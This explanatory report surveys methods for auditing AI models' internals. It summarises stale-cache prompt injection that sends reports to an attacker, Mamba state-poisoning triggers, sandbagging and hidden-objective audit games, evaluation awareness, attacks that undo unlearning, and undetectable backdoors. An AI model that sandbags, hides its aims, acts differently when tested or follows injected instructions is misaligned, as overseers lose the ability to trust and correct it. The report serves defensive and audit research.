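Weiss and colleagues had to group states into regions because a neural network's state is continuous. The toy network from the first section halves its stored number and adds the input. If the inputs are only 0 and 1, each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 inputs leaves a different number. An auditor who reads that number will hardly ever see the same state twice, so can't draw a diagram of a few states and the moves between them.

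Progress toward triggering a fault is also hard to recognize. Suppose a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens misbehaves after a password of three particular tokens. There are 125 trillion possible passwords. If the model stored a readable count of correct tokens, an auditor would need at most about 300,000 inputs, or 150,000 with saved states. But in a real model, every token changes a large part of the stored state, whether or not it belongs to the password. Reading the state helps only if the auditor can tell which of these changes bring the model closer to misbehaving.

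### States that no input can produce

An auditor with set access can put the network into any state and see what it does. This seems to avoid the search, but some of those states may never occur in use.

In the toy network, inputs of 0 and 1 keep the stored number below 2, because half of a number below 2 is less than 1, and adding an input of at most 1 gives a result below 2. Suppose the network produces a harmful output whenever the stored number is above 3. An auditor who sets the number to 10 will see the harmful output and may report a dangerous fault. The report would be a false alarm, because no user could trigger that output, unless an attacker could write to the memory directly.

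Setting each number to a value within its usual range can still produce a combination that the network could never reach. Suppose a network stores how many inputs it has received and how many of them were 1s. Both 3 and 5 are ordinary values for either number, but a network that has received three inputs can't have received five 1s. A large network stores millions of numbers with dependencies like this one, and usually nobody can write down all the dependencies.

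The remedy is to transplant only states that real inputs have produced:

1. Run the network on a real history and save its complete state.
2. Load that state back into the same run. The continuation shouldn't change, as in the save-and-restore test described earlier.
3. Load the state into a second run and give it the probe.
4. Compare the result with what the second run does in its own state, and with what it does in a state from a harmless history of the same length.

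This prevents false alarms about impossible states, but the auditor can only transplant states that some history has reached. In the 20-digit network, random inputs bring the count to 15 or more about once in 32,768 inputs, so a library of states recorded during ordinary use would probably contain few or none near the fault. If a state set by hand causes misbehaviour, the auditor should therefore treat it as a lead and look for inputs that reach it. If the search finds none, the state may still be reachable, because the search may have been too short.

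The auditor also has to transplant the whole state, because taking the number of inputs from one history and the number of 1s from another could recreate the impossible combination above. Even a complete network state may not match what the software stores elsewhere. For example, an auditor might load the KV cache of one conversation into a session whose transcript shows another. This mismatch may never arise in use, though some software does produce it.

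### A rejected branch that stayed in the cache

Agents often explore a course of action and then abandon it. The application deletes the abandoned messages from its transcript, but the session may still hold the KV cache that the model computed from them. Shah and Kathrotia included a stale cache as one step in their description of how an agent can fail. Zhang and Yang measured the effects such a cache can have in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (August 2026).

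In Zhang and Yang's main test, a model is instructed to deliver a confidential report to one approved recipient. The model then reads a message that names another recipient, controlled by an attacker. The application rejects this branch, deletes it from the transcript, and prompts the model to choose a recipient and deliver the report. They ran this last step in four ways.

| Condition | What the cache contains | What the model receives at the decision |
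|---|---|---|
| Stale cache | Instructions and rejected branch | Final request |
| Rebuilt cache | Instructions | Final request |
| Full restart | Nothing | Instructions and final request |
| Text still present | Nothing | Instructions, rejected branch and final request |

The model receives identical tokens in the first two conditions, and those tokens do not include the attacker's recipient. Any difference in its decision must therefore come from the cache.

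The experiment covered seven families of open-weight models, with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters. The attacker's message arrived as a retrieved document, a tool result or a user's message, and each of these had three wordings, from a neutral statement to a direct order. This gave nine cases for each model and 63 in total.

| Model | Sent to the attacker, stale cache | Sent to the attacker, rebuilt cache |
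|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 of 9 | 0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 of 9 | 0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 of 9 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 of 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| All | 25 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

The stale cache changed 25 of the 63 decisions. After a rebuild or a full restart, no report went to the attacker. Direct orders changed 10 of 21 decisions, but neutral statements still changed 7 of 21. In all 63 cases, the result with the stale cache matched the result with the text still present, so deleting the text from the transcript made no difference.

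A stale cache is longer than a rebuilt one, so the final request comes at a later position in the text, and this alone might have changed the decision. To check, the researchers took the rejected branch and replaced only the tokens that named the attacker's recipient with the same number of neutral tokens. None of the 25 decisions then went to the attacker. This control makes the result convincing because it shows that the attacker's tokens, rather than the extra length, changed the decision.

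The main tests used greedy decoding, which could make a near-tie look like a firm decision, so the researchers repeated the nine Phi-3.5-mini cases with sampling at two temperatures. With the stale cache, 358 of 360 samples went to the attacker, and with the rebuilt cache none did. The researchers also tested five kinds of action, including payments, file deletions and credential uploads. On the four models that had been susceptible, the stale cache changed 128 of 180 decisions.

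### An unreliable reset in ordinary software

Zhang and Yang built and swapped the caches directly for the main experiment, but the fault doesn't depend on that. They also wrote a small application that keeps a reference to each session's cache so that the next request can continue from it. Ordinary calls to start, explore, reject and decide produced the same 25 failures. An auditor who can only use an application could therefore find the problem by comparing a session that has rejected a branch with a new session that has the same transcript, but would need more access to attribute the difference to the cache.

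They also used LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents that has its own function for returning to an earlier point. On five of the models, 25 of 45 decisions favored the attacker after a rollback. The researchers checked LangGraph's saved record each time and confirmed that the attacker's message was gone. LangGraph restores the transcript but guarantees nothing about the cache, so both parts of the software were working as specified. In Lee and Yannakakis's terms, the application had an unreliable reset, which its logs did not show.

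Three repairs worked in every case where the researchers tried them: rebuilding the cache from the remaining transcript, cutting it back to its length before the branch, and restoring a snapshot from before the branch. A warning in the system prompt to ignore rejected content was unreliable. It reduced failures on five models from 25 of 45 to 14, and changed nothing for GLM-4-9B. The model can't follow such a warning consistently because nothing in the cache marks the content as rejected.

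Repairing one session also adds much less delay than emptying the whole server's cache. Zhang and Yang estimate 101 milliseconds for repairing one session and 6,481 milliseconds in total for emptying the cache when 64 customers share the server. They extrapolated both figures from measurements on a single system.

The three models that never chose the attacker still had the rejected branch in their caches. An output test can show that leftover content changes a decision, but a pass covers only the decisions tested. An auditor therefore needs read access to compare the retained cache with a rebuilt one. If the two are identical, every later request will get the same decision from either cache, provided that the rest of the system is deterministic and in the same state.

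The fault affects only sessions that keep a cache handle and add new tokens to the old cache. vLLM and SGLang are unaffected because they reuse a cached block only if its text is in the current request. Zhang and Yang didn't probe the hidden caches of commercial providers and recorded them as unknown. They also left out models with Mamba layers, whose stored state needs a different repair. An operator can cut the last tokens off a KV cache but can't separate them from the rest of a Mamba layer's state, so the practical choices for Mamba layers are to restore a snapshot or process the text again.

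### Inputs that overwrite a Mamba model's state

In January 2026, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, described short pieces of text that make a Mamba model lose what it had read earlier. For each number in its state, a Mamba layer computes

new number = A × old number + B × input

The toy network always halves its stored number, but a Mamba layer computes new values of A and B from each token. A lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the old number that survives. If the stored number is 8, 7.76 of it remains after three tokens with A = 0.99, but only 0.008 remains after three tokens with A = 0.1, and the new input dominates. An attacker can look for tokens that push A down. A Mamba layer can't recover what it has overwritten, whereas a transformer can still attend to its cached entries for the earlier text.

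To measure the damage, the researchers gave models the abstract of a scientific paper, then a trigger text, then six other abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first one. Mamba-2.8b was weak at this task even without a trigger, answering 62% correctly when guessing would give 50%. With one of seven handwritten triggers, it averaged 55%. Five of the seven triggers caused statistically significant but modest losses of 5 to 8 percentage points.

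The comparison with transformers is also imperfect. Pythia-2.8b, which matches Mamba-2.8b in size and training data, scored barely above chance even without a trigger, so its score had almost no room to fall. SmolLM3-3B stayed above 99% with every trigger, but it has had further training to follow instructions. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore base their claim that the weakness comes from the architecture on the mechanism, not this comparison. They did find that the models weren't simply following an instruction to forget. A trigger with a similar form but a harmless message lowered Mamba's score by 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for the version that mentioned deletion.

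The results also show that reading one layer's memory is not enough. The researchers searched for triggers that would overwrite the first layer's state, and succeeded almost completely, since the state afterward pointed in nearly the same direction whether or not the model had first read an abstract. Yet most of these optimized triggers harmed the answers less than the handwritten ones did, so an auditor who read only the first layer would have overestimated their damage. A better warning sign was the size of the output of block 29, in the middle of the network, just after the trigger, which had a correlation of −0.97 with the score.

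### Whether hybrids share the weakness

In a hybrid model, the attention layers could recover the lost information. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, answered almost every question correctly despite the seven handwritten triggers. One optimized trigger reduced it to guessing, but that trigger contained a special control token and had the same effect on Pythia, a plain transformer. It is therefore poor evidence of a weakness specific to Mamba.

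Le Mercier and colleagues find better evidence in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. On their scale from 0 to 1, the score for attacks on Jamba rose from 0.49 with plain injected instructions to 0.74 with a combined prefix that resembles their triggers. For Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.51, and for Llama-3.3-70B it fell from 0.27 to 0.17.

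This still doesn't establish that a corrupted state caused the rise. The combined prefix includes an order to ignore earlier instructions, which appears to have backfired on the larger Llama. Another prefix, which imitates a finished answer but lacks that order, raised the success of attacks by a factor of 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama. The models also differ in their training.

With set access, an auditor could test this more directly. They could run Jamba on a document containing a trigger, then on the same document with the trigger replaced by a harmless sentence of equal length. They could then copy the Mamba layers' state from the harmless run into the triggered run and see whether the attack still succeeded. This resembles Zhang and Yang's control, but it would leave the attention layers with a cache from one text and the Mamba layers with a state from another. No single input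 would produce that combination, so the auditor would also need to do the same swap between two harmless documents to see how much the mismatch alone disturbs the model.

### Detecting the triggers

In March 2026, the same researchers published a detector in *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026). It passes each document through a separate Mamba model and reads the outputs of that model's blocks at every token. A classifier made of decision trees labels each token as harmful or harmless. Because the detector runs separately from the model it protects, its user needs no access to that model's internals, but the detector also can't show whether that model's state was damaged.

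They tested it on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: unchanged, with one or two triggers inserted, and with harmless sentences inserted in the same places. The third version prevents the classifier from succeeding just by detecting inserted text. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents found with the share of flagged documents that are harmful.

| Triggers in the test | F1 score for whole documents |
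|---|---|
| All seen in training | 99.3% |
| One left out of training at a time | 96.9% on average |
| A whole group of similar triggers left out | 91.6% on average, 82.2% for the hardest group |

A third of the documents in this test contained triggers, probably far more than in real use. Judging from the published figures, the detector found 83% of the harmful documents in the hardest group and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. If 100 out of 10,000 résumés contained such triggers, it would catch about 83 of them and also flag around 900 harmless ones. With familiar triggers, it would catch about 99 and wrongly flag around 40.

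The most common errors involved semicolons, dashes, the pronoun "I" and words such as "System" and "Answer". Le Mercier and colleagues warn that particular groups of people may use some of these more often, and recommend that a person review every flagged résumé. The detector processes about 1,000 tokens per second with less than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it is fast and light enough to run on every document. The researchers tested it only on résumés and with only 15 triggers, and didn't test it against attackers who know how it works and try to evade it.

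## Reading and changing activations, gradients and weights

The CLASP detector reads activations in a separate model. With enough access, an auditor can study the target model's own activations in a similar way. The auditor may also be able to change activations during a run, use gradients to search for inputs, or train the model further. The developer must provide something different for each of these operations.

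| Operation | What the interface has to allow | What a positive result shows | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe | Running chosen texts and copying out activations from a chosen layer and token | The activations contain a certain piece of information | An interface that returns only text |
| Change activations | Overwriting or adding to activations partway through a run | Those activations affect the output | Compiled software with no place for a hook |
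| Search with gradients | A backward pass from a chosen output to the input | A particular input causes the behaviour | Kernels without a backward pass, or rounded activations |
| Fine-tune | Training the weights or an adapter on the auditor's data | A little training brings out an ability | Weights available only in quantized form |

### When gradients are missing

To compute a gradient, the software runs the network forwards, then works back through the same operations, applying at each one a rule for how its output changes with its input. Kernels written for serving customers often lack these rules because serving doesn't use them. In that case, the auditor needs a slower version of the software that includes the rules. The auditor should first check that the two versions' logits match to within the noise floor.

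Quantized weights cause a different problem because rounding can erase small training updates. If the software can store weights only as multiples of 0.1, a training step that adds 0.01 to a weight of 0.4 has no effect, because 0.41 rounds back to 0.4. Auditors can avoid this by leaving the weights fixed and training an adapter stored with more digits.

Gradients with respect to the input can still be computed when the weights are quantized and fixed. If the output is 0.4 times the input, it rises by 0.4 per unit whether or not 0.4 is a rounded number. But some software also rounds the activations. A tiny change to the input then usually leaves the rounded activation unchanged, so the gradient is zero and can't guide a search. The usual workaround is to ignore the rounding during the backward pass, which gives approximate gradients.

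Quantization can also change what the auditor finds. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that quantization can undermine unlearning, training meant to remove a model's knowledge of a subject. An auditor who tests the full-precision model should therefore repeat the test on the quantized version if customers get that version.

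### Probes and models that underperform on purpose

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (1, 4) when a model makes honest statements and (3, 4) when it makes dishonest ones. A probe that uses the difference between these averages, (2, 0), as its multipliers ignores the second activation and checks whether the first is above 2, the midpoint between 1 and 3. It would label (2.8, 9) as dishonest. How well a probe works also depends on which layer it reads, as the lie-detection results in the next section show.

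Auditors can use probes to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried this in a game between two teams in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a hidden password. A blue team had to find those two without wrongly flagging the others. The table gives the blue team's overall confidence that each model was sandbagging, before and after the team was allowed to train the models.

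| Model | What the red team had made | Before training access | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a much smaller model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

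A verdict was correct if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or at 50% or less for an honest model. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes. It got only Oak right, and reported that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

The probes had given the opposite result. The team trained them on activations recorded while each model role-played an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world. Cedar's scores were clearly elevated across many tasks, more consistently than any other model's. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, partly because the double negatives of Baobab and Oak also triggered them, as the red team had hoped.

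As a useful positive control, the team told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's score rose as accuracy fell. The score did not rise on Oak, so the team discarded that probe. Later analysis confirmed that the probe couldn't detect when Oak was sandbagging.

### Looking for underperformance in the answers alone

An auditor without access to a model's internals can look for test scores too low to come from an honest attempt. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows this idea from clinical neuropsychology. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and the chance of getting 15 or fewer is about 1%. A test-taker who scores that low probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

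*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform tend to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks option C scores about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, which looks like guessing. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) uses this tendency by shuffling the options and examining which positions the model picks.

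Neither test would be likely to catch Cedar. The red team had trained it to match the smaller model's probabilities for each token, so its mistakes resembled those of a model that really was weaker. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers only the question that its training examples define. A natural-language autoencoder produces a description without being asked anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the target model. One copy receives the activations at a single token and writes a short description of them. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. The researchers train both to reduce the reconstruction error, and score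 them by

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average)

The score is the fraction by which the reconstruction reduces the error from always guessing the average. Both errors are average squared distances. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

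Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

The audit also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that the model represents its situation as a test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but the researchers wanted to detect unwritten suspicions. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had another model grade the descriptions. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to being tested, they counted the response as showing evaluation awareness.

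By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned in its written output that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

Because a single flagged description is enough to count a response, the measure is sensitive to false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag about 5% of responses with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Two researchers agreed with the grader on 97% of 186 descriptions, but that sample is too small to rule out such an error rate. The low rate of flagged responses in real conversations is better evidence that the grader rarely makes this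 mistake, at least on ordinary text.

The researchers also tried to change the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They shifted its activations towards or away from those produced by a prompt about being tested, and the measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they used. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use, the measured awareness stayed the same or fell on each, though some of the differences were within the noise. These results suggest that the measure probably tracks something real.

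However, the percentages are only useful for comparison. On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a response of several thousand.

The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they described general themes rather than details, or when they recurred across several tokens. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about what the model was computing that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses to confirm by other methods.

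This method needs more access than a probe because both copies start from the target's weights. It also takes a lot of compute. Training the copies for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so covering every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### Changing activations during a run

An auditor who changes an activation and sees the output change has evidence that the activation matters. In the probe example, the auditor can add (2, 0) to the activations of an honest statement, which moves them to where those of dishonest statements usually are. This is called steering. It resembles the memory transplants of the previous section, except that it changes values within a step instead of stored values. Any large enough change can disrupt a network, so the auditor also needs to try random changes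 of the same size for comparison.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 by editing text descriptions of its activations. They asked the model for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the old and new versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than after a random change. This is evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

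Setting activations to zero can also bring out hidden abilities. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, asked four open-weight models 400 general-knowledge questions under two prompts, one asking for correct answers and one giving the model a reason to answer wrongly. They then proceeded as follows:

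1. Record the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt.
2. For each pair of heads, measure how strongly their outputs vary together across the questions, and link the strongest 25% of pairs.
3. Sort the heads into groups with many internal links, using only honest answers.
4. For each head, count its links within its group under both prompts, and find the heads that lose the most links when the model underperforms.
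5. Set the outputs of those heads to zero at the last token of the prompt and test the model again.

Suppose a model has 1,001 heads, so each can link to 1,000 others. If a head has 80 links inside its group under the honest prompt and 50 under the other prompt, its score is 0.050 − 0.080 = −0.030, which makes it a strong candidate for step 5.

The researchers tried four ways of grouping the heads in each of the four models. In all 16 combinations, links within groups became rarer under the underperformance prompt, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest prompt changed their frequency by at most 0.24 points. In all 16 combinations, zeroing the selected heads recovered more of the lost accuracy than zeroing random heads did on average, even when the random heads came from the same layers or had similar numbers of links. Zeroing the selected heads lowered accuracy under the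 honest prompt by at most 1.25 points.

The random comparisons are good evidence that the choice of heads matters. But choosing the heads relies on a prompt under which the model is known to answer honestly, and an auditor who suspects that a model underperforms on every test may not have such a prompt.

### Searching for inputs with gradients

An auditor can also search for an input that produces the behaviour, instead of changing activations. Gradients make this search much faster. The auditor defines a loss that is low when the model gives the forbidden answer, then computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the numbers that represent each input token.

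Suppose two numbers represent a token, the current token is (1, 1), and the gradient of the loss is (2, −1). Replacing the token with (0, 1) should change the loss by about 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 0 = −2. Replacing it with (1, 2) should change the loss by about 2 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, so (0, 1) looks better. These estimates are reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large change, so the search checks the most promising candidates by running them through the model.

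A 20-token text has about a million possible single-token replacements if the vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens. One backward pass ranks them all, whereas a tester without gradients would need a separate forward pass for each.

If the search finds a harmful input, anyone can replay it to confirm the result. A failed search is much weaker evidence, as Che and colleagues' results show. They tried 11 attacks on each of 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained by various methods to forget hazardous biology. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and two of those used gradients. The other six tampered with the model's activations or weights. The table shows the share of biology questions that versions made with four of the methods answered correctly. The original model scored 0.70, and guessing would give about 0.25.

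| Unlearning method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

An auditor who could change only the prompt might have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, but tampering restored nearly all of it. TAR was the most robust method, but it damaged the model so badly that its output was often not fluent.

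### Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities

Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. Che and colleagues trained either an adapter or all the weights for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. The more effective of the two methods matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a separate set of prompt attacks, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the researchers, on 60 models. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

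If a model's weights are public, this directly tests what any user could do. For a closed model, it gives a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might achieve. The evidence for both uses comes from versions of a single small model, so the size of the gap may differ in other models.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so the auditor has to distinguish new abilities from existing ones that the training brought out. In the second phase of the sandbagging game, the blue team trained models on one solved example of a task, repeated many times, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar improved so much across tasks that the team correctly identified it as sandbagging. In later tests, the same training raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The improvement from training may therefore greatly overstate how much a model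 was holding back.

Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and a trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the example. Keeping only the most improved version also favours scores that were high by chance.

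The blue team ended with two correct verdicts out of five. It gained correct verdicts on Cedar and Maple but lost the one on Oak, partly because it ran out of time to train models on hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The training has to use the task in question. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar but not with Oak's narrow sandbagging, and training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on either. Models with an implanted password may also be easier to unlock than models that learned to underperform in some other way.

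Fine-tuning can also damage a model, which could hide the ability the auditor is looking for. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for tampered models, suggests that auditors can use a single general test as a first warning of this damage. When tampering lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, by at least 10%, scores on each of four other ability tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

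### Whether internals help to find a hidden aim

Finding an unknown aim is harder than testing for sandbagging, where the auditor at least knows which ability to examine. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which auditors try to find one. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about 52 invented errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal why. One invented error was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so the model would put chocolate in an omelette.

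Three of the four teams worked out the hidden aim. The fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. This result provides little evidence about the value of access to internals, because the successful teams made their breakthrough by finding the documents about reward models in the training data. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model about them. Isolating the value of internals would have required giving several teams the same data and withholding the weights and activations from some of them.

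The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked through the active features until it found one linked to the documents. Searching the training data for text with a similar meaning to that sentence worked equally well, without using the model's internals.

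Access to internals did help when the researchers started from the omelette recipe. When they searched the data for the recipe, they found only more recipes, but some of the features active during the model's answer were about reward-model errors. Turning these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later ran a fairer comparison with a model trained in the same way, varying the tools they gave to an AI agent that did the auditing. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with a natural-language autoencoder found the aim in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Access to internals therefore helped, but the agents still failed in most runs. The gain also depended on the layer, as explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned some of the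 model's odd habits but not reward models.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing on a single target model can't show which auditing tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour either through documents describing it or through example conversations, and then trained the models not to confess, by a milder or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

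An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each investigation it submitted 10 guesses, and it succeeded if at least one was right.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
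| Chat and starting the model's reply for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three techniques, without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals, but the auditor has to control the raw text that enters the model, including the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A customer interface may not allow this, so an auditor whose contract provides only for "black-box access" should explicitly request this control.

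The five tools that read or changed activations helped with some models and hurt with others.

| How the researchers trained the model | Average change from adding an activation tool |
|---|---|
| Documents, milder training against confession | +6.7 points |
| Conversations, milder training | +0.9 points |
| Documents, stronger training | −3.5 points |
| Conversations, stronger training | −3.8 points |

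On models with example conversations and the stronger training, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. An auditor who had tested the tools only on the easiest models would have greatly overestimated how well they work on these harder ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues call part of the problem the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool turns up useful evidence but the agent doesn't reach the right answer. They give three reasons. First, agents often don't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. Second, misleading output can take up the agent's time. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those. Third, agents misread good evidence. For a model that cheated by writing programs around the expected test answers, a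 sparse autoencoder found features about the format of inputs and outputs in programming contests, but the agents asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

The results therefore measure how well one small model used these tools, and a stronger agent or a person might learn more from the same activations. The researchers had also implanted every behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops during ordinary training. None of these models had been instructed to evade a particular audit method. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) found that a target model could mislead both black-box and white-box methods.

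### Backdoors that no practical inspection can find

There is a mathematical argument that better tools won't help auditors find some hidden behaviours. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. They prove two separate results.

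| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| What the inspector has | Answers to any inputs | The complete network, the training data and the random numbers used |
| What no efficient inspector can do | Find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ | Tell whether the network has a backdoor |
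| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems, or a problem called sparse PCA, are hard |

An inspector is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

The black-box backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a check to the model that treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the company's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

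White-box access helps only partly here. The company doesn't try to hide the signature check, so an inspector who studies the weights might notice it, but they still couldn't produce an input that passes it. This case is harder than the 20-digit network of the previous section, where reading the stored count was enough to find the trigger. Retraining may not remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that its gradients are all zero, which means gradient descent changes nothing.

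In the white-box result, the company hides the backdoor in the random numbers that training starts from. In one version, the network computes many features of the form cos(2π(g · x + b)), where x is the input and g and b are random, and adds them up with trained weights. The sign of the sum decides the answer. The company chooses each g so that adding a secret key to x shifts g · x by about a half plus a whole number. This reverses the sign of each feature (for example, cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 but cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81), so the sum changes sign and the answer flips. Telling the chosen numbers from random ones would require solving a lattice problem believed to be hard.

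This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees an input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on any other input. The proof covers only simple networks whose first layer is drawn at random and never trained, so it doesn't establish that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Besides examining the weights, an auditor could supply the random numbers used in training and verify that the developer followed the agreed procedure, which would prevent the developer from planting this backdoor.

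*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can only add labelled examples to the training data, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn any rule the attacker installs. The attacker can install only rules that ordinary training can learn from those examples, and the defender can run the same training. The proof doesn't cover the 2022 backdoors, which attackers insert through the random numbers or the weights.

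Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret made the rule hard to learn, both stayed at chance. However, the defender needs examples known to trigger the backdoor, and the weights alone don't provide them. An auditor might get some from earlier incidents or other testers, but an attacker who makes triggers rare enough can leave the auditor with none.

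## How much access a given audit question needs

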